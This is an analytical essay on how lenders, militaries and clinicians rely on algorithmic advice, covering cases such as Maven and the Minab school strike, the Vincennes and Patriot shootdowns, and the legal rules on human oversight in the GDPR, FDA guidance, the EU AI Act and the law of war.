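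Lenders that share a model can all wrongly refuse the same applicant. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse one good applicant in 100,000, but if they use the same score, all five will refuse one in ten. With a shared score, another bank's refusal would give a loan officer no independent evidence against the applicant.

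The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike and so amplify stress in markets. It also raised the small number of companies that supply the technology as a concern. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025) adds that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and lend too much as a result.

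These are warnings about what could happen, and there is little evidence that it is already happening. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common suppliers of models made up 44% of all those named. This figure measures concentration among suppliers, not whether the firms make the same decisions. The Financial Stability Board found in a further report in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI and lacked comparable data.

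One experiment suggests that language models might even reduce herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, had models trade in a simulated market. The models relied more on their own information, and copied other traders less, than human participants had in earlier experiments. But instructions to maximise profit could induce them to follow the crowd. Each model also received its own private signal, which real firms that buy the same data and model may lack.

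In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2026) proposes that car lenders keep human underwriters as a safeguard against shocks that are absent from a model's training data. If this is right, a comparison made in years without such shocks, such as the one that favoured software in car lending, understates the value of underwriters. They would protect a lender only if they still made enough decisions of their own to stay in practice and did not all rely on the same score.

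## Military advice

Armed forces seldom have records of outcomes comparable to a lender's repayment records. The evidence on how well they use advice comes mostly from inquiries into disasters, a few experiments with people who were not at war, and counts of strikes and deaths by outside groups.

### What Maven does for a headquarters

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the best-known decision support system in the US armed forces. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET report (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), describes how systems of this kind take in sensor readings, satellite images, intelligence reports, weather data and the positions of friendly units, and link information about the same place or object. Each user then sees what their job requires. An air defender might see approaching aircraft and the units that could intercept them, while an artillery officer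 might see a ranked list of threats with a suggested unit to attack each one. Once someone has decided, the software can write the order in the right format and send it. It therefore helps with all four stages from gathering information to carrying out a decision, but people still decide what to attack.

Other armies have similar systems. Ukraine's Delta combines reports from battlefield sensors, and Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to suggest targets in Gaza.

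Maven's first trial with the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every American combatant command had licences.

The most quoted figure for Maven's speed also comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps. In 2022, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the two teams' performance comparable but gives no error rate for either. The comparison also doesn't separate Maven's effect from that of other improvements over those 19 years, such as better sensors and communications.

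A smaller team has fewer hours for checking. Suppose a headquarters has three days to prepare 1,000 targets. Twenty people on 12-hour shifts have 720 working hours, or 43 minutes of one person's time per target, which must also cover all their other work. Two thousand people would have 72 hours per target. Most of that time would go on work that software can do faster, but some would go on spotting possible mistakes.

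### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed that the Airbus was an F-14 fighter. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military identification signal. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which showed the aircraft climbing and sending a signal of the kind airliners use. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. If the captain had relied on the system's data alone, he might not have fired.

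Aegis supplied correct measurements, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues overstate what the system did when they write that it correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The display also made it hard to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. An operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen during a battle, and only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and its destruction.

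In 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake. On 23 March, the software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a radar-homing missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the software's criteria for radar-homing missiles were too broad and that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats and covered false alarms too little.

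| | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the system | Correct altitude and identification signal | Friendly aircraft classified as missiles |
| What the crew did | Reported the opposite and fired | Accepted the classification and fired |
| Time available | About seven minutes from take-off | About one minute for the Tornado |
| What could have exposed the error | Comparing altitude readings already on board | Information from outside the battery |
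| Deaths | 290 | 3 |

Telling crews to trust their systems more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot losses more likely. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in its review that Patriot was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. Both suited the heavy missile attacks that the army had designed Patriot to counter.

In the Iraq war, missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had recognised every real missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for one, it would have produced about four false classifications alongside nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its "missile" labels would have been wrong. At the same error rate, almost all the labels would have been right in a mass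 missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the sky. The crews therefore needed to know how many friendly aircraft were flying at least as much as how accurate the software was.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which reports that two American Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

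In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (AP, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

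Nobody has published a final death toll. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Shalev cites independent investigators who counted 157, including 123 children. The UN mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes, including 22 deaths in the town of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab. Iranian state media reported 168, and an earlier Bloomberg article reported nearly 200. Bloomberg's later wording, more than 150 dead including at least 123 children, is the safest summary.

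How the school became a target is much less certain. The Pentagon had not released its own report by mid-October, and officials planned to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Nearly everything known about the report's contents comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They were close to the investigation, but may have had reasons to blame the software or the staff cuts.

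In their account, the error began in the official target database, which still listed the site as a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard. According to an earlier Bloomberg report, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. Analysts reportedly reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the entry. The *New York Times* reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images.

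The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to update it by hand. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office described its deficiencies as long-standing, and its replacement is years late. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, updating the records of critical targets there took more than a year. Commanders therefore cannot expect to correct a country's neglected records in the last week before a war.

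The government wanted an overwhelming first strike, and planners had only days to prepare it. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The school's record, which had carried the wrong label for years, went into Maven with those of other potential targets, and Maven's output listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets that day. As The New Indian Express points out, none of this establishes that a model chose the school without human involvement.

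Some officers at Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but could not explain why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who knew the firm's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

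If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, because officers took the absence of a warning as evidence that a record was sound. The strength of that evidence depends on what the software checks for. Suppose the records of 1% of targets are badly out of date. If the software catches 80% of these, a target without a warning has a 0.2% chance of being one of them. If the software doesn't check, the chance is still 1%, which means ten wrong targets in a list of 1,000. The screen looks the same in both cases, but somebody at Central Command could have found out which applied by giving Maven a few records known to be out of date.

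People reviewed the target, in a process that normally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high from one stage to the next. But reviewers who all start from the same record and old image tend to miss the same things, so later reviews may add almost nothing to the first.

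Two further checks might have brought in new information. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which officials review new images and disagreements about what a site is. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. It also had a team that studied risks to civilians, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts reduced the team from ten people to one. Officials said no member reviewed the school. Such a review was optional, and Bloomberg's sources did not know whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

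After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to one person familiar with the work. It has caught some anomalies. This suggests that software could have done the check that officers wrongly assumed it was doing. Officers still need to know how many stale records the function misses, or they will again trust the software without good reason when it flags nothing.

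### Cadets and civilians with the same advice

Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to wrong advice. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After their first answer, most saw a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

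These are the results for AI advice in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check it:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, predicted share of wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Right answers in untimed practice | 77% | 52% |

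Cadets therefore followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. The study attributes this to their military education and experience with AI, which it says made them better judges of when to trust it. But cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. In the practice round, civilians did barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice instead. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation, although five untimed pictures are a rough measure of how well someone recognises aircraft in seven seconds.

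The experiment is weak evidence on whether officers reject good advice. Both groups were recorded as rejecting right advice nearly half of the time, and the study concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. But it counts people as following advice only if they switched to it. The 516 trials are about as many as the design would produce if they included every easier trial with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer after seeing right advice would count as having rejected it. Since cadets usually recognised the aircraft, most of their 229 "rejections" were probably of this kind.

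Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" than when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%, counting human and AI advisers together). Civilians changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. Paying attention to a test record is a good habit, but it could not improve answers in this experiment because the description had no connection with whether the advice was right.

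The three-year gap between the surveys is also a problem, because language models became widely known in that time. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about AI. This is true of the first answer, but less clearly true of the decision to change it. The worst outcome cadets risked was a wrong answer, and they received a bonus of 0.1% of their course mark for taking part. The study also did not test errors of omission, the kind that officials describe at Minab.

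An earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), used the same test with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them more likely to over-rely on AI until they have further training. The result for the most knowledgeable people is uncertain, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 adults correctly answered both questions about how AI works, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

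### Somalia before and after Maven

If advice from Maven makes strikes more accurate, as its supporters say, fewer civilians should die per strike. The only published attempt to check this over several years concerns Somalia. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which the Smart System grew, began with software that detects people and vehicles in drone video. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an article for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that it reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. The group's counts for the two years before and after are in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026):

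| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death count more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but that increase is small enough to be due to chance.

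The rules also changed during the first period. The Intercept (2020) says that President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, though the White House would not confirm the designation. This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The effect on practice may have been smaller than it seems. Informed Comment (2018) reports that General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded American forces in Africa, said in April 2017 that he would keep the near-certainty standard. But he no longer needed White House approval for each strike, which would by itself make strikes more frequent.

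The timing of the increase fits the change in rules better than the arrival of Maven. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in the rest of 2017 after the designation, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018, according to SpaceWar. The rate was just under four a month both before and after December 2017. The next jump came in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. Amnesty and Airwars may count strikes differently, but a sudden effect of Maven should be visible in either count.

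Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm. The figures are equally poor evidence that it increased harm, since nobody outside the military knows which strikes used it. Bot Mutiny also cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. They had trained on video from Somalia, so they may have done better there. Palantir responded to the findings by calling its technology critical to protecting civilians, but offered no figures on civilian harm.

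A correct detection can contribute to disputed deaths. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, says that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. Maven was right that a vehicle was there, but a better vehicle detector would not have helped determine whether the people inside were fighters.

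### Disputed accounts of Lavender

Israel's Lavender system scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, from interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers said a sample check had found the system right about 90% of the time, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied this, describing the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources and saying analysts had to examine each target independently.

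Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. They write in a footnote, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, that the accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders cannot check either version because the records are secret.

The two accounts differ on who was at fault. If officers approved names in 20 seconds against their orders, the problem was how individuals used the advice. If commanders had decided that a certain score was enough, an officer who followed it was obeying a policy, and training officers to resist automation bias would have changed nothing. By the formula for when to act on a probability, a strike on a person who is 90% likely to be a militant makes sense only to someone who considers killing a civilian no more than nine times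 as bad as letting a militant go. This calculation leaves out anyone else in the building. If the sample was representative, a 10% error rate would mean that 3,700 of 37,000 people were wrongly marked.

### The case for wider use

Commanders value these systems mainly for their speed. Admiral Cooper wrote in March 2026 that people would always make the final decision to shoot, and that AI tools could do work in seconds that had taken hours or days. In a battle between two armies, a slow decision can also get people killed, because the enemy's artillery may fire again or move before anyone responds.

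Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that large human staffs also make terrible mistakes, such as NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. American databases still listed the embassy at its old address three years after it had moved. That error closely resembles the one at Minab, and it happened without Maven. This suggests that abandoning the software would not have protected the school unless somebody had also corrected the record.

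The main proposal is to use decision support systems for more than targeting. One case study is supplying ammunition to artillery units, where planners must combine information about stocks, trucks and expected firing. Another is planning air missions, which now takes 72 hours. The main obstacle in both is access to data, because units keep much of it in their own slides and spreadsheets. Better links between databases would also have helped at Minab, where the analyst's remark was in digital form but never reached the people who needed it.

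Supply is a good area in which to rely heavily on software. If the software recommends too few shells for a battery, somebody notices within days and sends more, and the planners learn how far to trust the next recommendation. Targeting mistakes are irreversible and often go undiscovered, so relying on software as heavily there requires much stronger evidence.

Time saved in preparation could also be used for better checks. A headquarters could have an analyst look at a recent image of each proposed target without seeing its label and write down what it appears to be. At ten minutes per target, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. An analyst shown a football pitch and painted walls would probably not have written "naval facility". Before the attack on Iran, the order to strike so many targets on the first day used up much of the time Maven had saved.

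## What the law asks of the person who decides

A law can require a person to approve each decision, or it can require that the person be able to judge the advice first. An official who signs without reading satisfies only the first kind of law. Most current rules for hospitals, lenders and armed forces are closer to the second kind, but many bind the company that makes the software or the organisation that uses it. The duties of the person who decides come mostly from older law, such as negligence and the law of war.

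### Advice that a clinician can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four conditions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information of the kind found in records and guidelines. It must advise health professionals rather than patients. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

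To meet this last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, so that a clinician can tell whether the test patients resembled her own. The output should also show which inputs were missing or corrupted. In the agency's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The agency also cites automation bias as a reason, noting that it gets worse when people must act quickly.

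A warning that two drugs interact can therefore be exempt. Software that marks mammograms is a device because it analyses images, even if a radiologist can easily check the marks. Devices can still be sold, but the FDA oversees them, which partly makes up for checks that a clinician has no time to do. Exempt software only has to make a review possible, and it stays exempt even if doctors accept every recommendation without reviewing it.

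The FDA made its guidance more lenient in January 2026. According to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list, or a risk score for a specific disease. The FDA still holds that a specific answer fails the conditions for exclusion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a score for the risk of future heart problems, based on facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The FDA still oversees similar scores for the next 24 hours, and it does not specify how much longer the period must be for a score to avoid oversight. Developers may also give shorter explanations than before.

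The FDA issued the new version on 6 January without asking for public comment, then replaced it on 29 January. Neither version is binding, and the agency could withdraw its leniency without a change in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA law, find much of the new text helpful but warn that risk scores nobody has properly validated may endanger patients. Hospitals will probably receive more scores that no regulator has examined, so they have more reason to test them themselves.

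### Liability for following or overriding

If a patient is harmed, a court asks whether the doctor took reasonable care. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that American law generally holds the physician liable for negligence even when AI was involved. The vendor's liability is limited, and the hospital may share liability, depending on the facts. A doctor can't defend a careless decision just by saying that the software recommended it. Overriding advice that turns out to be correct isn't automatically negligent, but it may look bad afterwards.

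In one experiment, mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice, once before seeing the AI's result and once after. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) puts the relative difference at almost 50%. The radiologist made the same mistake either way, so jurors were judging how carefully she seemed to have worked.

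Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong also reduces blame. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* describes an experiment with 1,334 American adults that tested this using figures such as the false discovery rate, the share of alerts that are wrong. If six alerts in seven are false, a radiologist who dismissed one was not obviously careless, but jurors can't be told the rate unless someone has measured it. A hospital that tests its software locally therefore collects evidence that may protect its staff.

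Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked people to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected AI advice, in cases that all ended in harm. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting advice to give standard care. Rejecting advice to give non-standard care, and giving standard care instead, did not protect them in the same way. A doctor who wanted only to avoid blame would therefore have a reason to accept standard advice even for a patient who needed something else. All these results come from people reacting to hypothetical cases, and a real jury would also hear expert witnesses and a judge's instructions.

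### When a credit score is itself the decision

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. The EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen*, known as the SCHUFA ruling, made it much harder for a lender to avoid this rule by having an officer sign each refusal.

A German woman, OQ, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, nobody would have to explain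 it properly, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the score worked.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, this conclusion rests on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The legal status of a score therefore depends on how people use it. But a high refusal rate is weak evidence of reliance. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its officers would have refused 95 of them without seeing the score, the score hardly mattered. If they would have refused only 40, it changed at least 56 decisions. To show that its officers really decide, a bank needs a sample of judgments they made before seeing the score.

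Following the score may still be the best policy, so the ruling does not mean that officers should override it more often. When they do follow it, the scoring is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. Applicants must also be able to ask for a person to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

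A later case settled what a company must tell the applicant. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. It may help to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. Giving her the algorithm is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

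American law also requires reasons, but it does not require a human decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. The reasons must be the real ones, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repayment. If a lender combines a score with an officer's judgment, the reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed. So an officer who rejects someone with a good score must state her own objections.

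American banks had followed guidance called SR 11-7 for managing their models since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance, issued with two other regulators, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review of a model by independent experts with enough influence to get it changed. It sets no comparable standard for the officer who reviews one loan.

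Banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for not following SR 26-2, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. A loan officer who asks a language model for advice is therefore using a tool the guidance does not cover, and the bank has to work out its own controls. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described a request for information on such systems as still planned.

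### The EU's rule on human oversight

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that users be able to judge the advice. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a high-risk system to reach its buyer in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

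Awareness is the weakest of these demands. Users who know about automation bias may still have no time to check an answer, or no way to recognise a wrong one. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies that supply the software and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can add a warning to the screen but can't reduce a nurse's caseload. The paper also says the awareness requirement is likely to be difficult to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning or training course exists much more easily than that users are paying attention.

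When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also bars the user from acting on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Exceptions are possible for police and border control.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them:

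| System | New date |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring of individuals | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years. The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied to every AI system at work. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the lack of technical standards as one reason for the later dates. Hospitals and banks can still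 use Articles 14 and 26 as a checklist before the rules apply.

### The duty to verify a target

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once activated, and weapons that suggest targets to their own operators.

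Planning software such as Maven is not a weapon, because a crew elsewhere fires the missile after an officer approves the target. Critics argue that the directive therefore misses software that can influence an attack as much as a weapon's own electronics do. One reply is that a rule covering everything that informs a strike would have to include maps and spreadsheets, and that the law of war already binds the approving officer. This is a fair point about the directive's scope, but it assumes that the officer can judge the target, which the directive doesn't require anyone to establish for planning software.

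The law of war does ask more of an officer than a signature. It contains three duties, which the United States accepts in substance although it has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets them out most fully:

- *Distinction*: attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects as such.
- *Precaution*: do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to limit harm to civilians.
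- *Proportionality*: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.

A high score on a target helps with distinction at most, because proportionality also depends on who else is in the building.

The duty of precaution depends heavily on the meaning of "feasible". The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available at the time, which avoids the hindsight that distorts many studies of reliance. The crew of a ship under attack may have only minutes. A government that chooses the date of its offensive, as the American government did before the strike on Minab, has more control over how long its staff can spend on each target. If a headquarters could have checked a target by preparing a shorter list or starting earlier, it is hard to accept that checking was not feasible, though lawyers may still disagree about how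 far military urgency justifies the schedule.

Individual guilt is harder to establish than a breach of these duties. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so an officer who honestly believed a wrong label may not be guilty of it. The state is still responsible for what its forces did.

International talks have focused on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly also arranged informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 on AI in the military domain, a subject broad enough to include decision support. These let governments compare positions but create no legal duties.

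### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in a weak reviewing role a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected, leaving a confusing situation to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

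Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also give officials a reason to adopt software they would otherwise reject. If a system is too unreliable to decide alone, adding a reviewer who can't recognise its errors does not make it acceptable. Green would require an agency to justify the system and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to democratic review. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* recommends this shift from human to institutional oversight as a promising remedy for the Act's reliance on individuals.

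Supporters of holding a named person responsible reply that somebody has to answer for the decision. A refused borrower or a bereaved family can question a person, and a court can compel that person to explain. People who expect to be questioned may also take more care. When an institution is responsible, each department can blame another, and nobody may end up answering for the decision. Removing the officer's name from a strike order would not improve the strike and might make it harder to investigate.

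Both arguments can be right, because answering for a decision is different from taking all the blame for it. A reviewer can reasonably be required to explain what she saw and why she approved a case. If she explains that she had 20 seconds and one screen, whoever set those limits should be questioned next. Organisations can prepare for this by recording who chose the alert threshold, the staffing and the time allowed, as well as who approved each case. Elish's objection is strongest when the records name only the reviewer.

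### What makes a review real

A reviewer needs time, information, competence and the authority to refuse. No single rule secures all four, but an organisation can check each of them itself:

| The reviewer needs | Closest legal rule | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | FDA guidance denies the exemption to software for urgent decisions | Minutes available per case, against minutes a proper check takes |
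| Information | Article 14 requires that users can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Whether the reviewer can see evidence that the software did not use |
| Competence | Article 26 requires competence and training | How often the reviewer catches wrong advice in test cases |
| Authority to refuse | Articles 14 and 26 require the power to override | What happened to people who refused |

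The time a reviewer needs is the easiest requirement to calculate and to ignore. Article 26 doesn't mention time, unless it counts as "support". Suppose an officer has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check takes six minutes. She can check only 80 properly and has to sign the other 120 without doing so. It would be more honest to choose the 80 by risk and record the rest as automatic decisions, though this may bring in other legal duties. Managers would also see how much unreviewed work they have been accepting.

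A person can have formal authority to overrule a system but be unable to use that authority in practice. An officer may have an override button but also a daily quota, a manager who asks about every refusal, and no alternative to offer if she rejects the system's advice. One sign of trouble is that refusing the advice takes a written justification while approving it takes one click. Requiring a short reason for a sample of approvals would make the two choices more equal and give a court or an auditor something better than a signature to examine.
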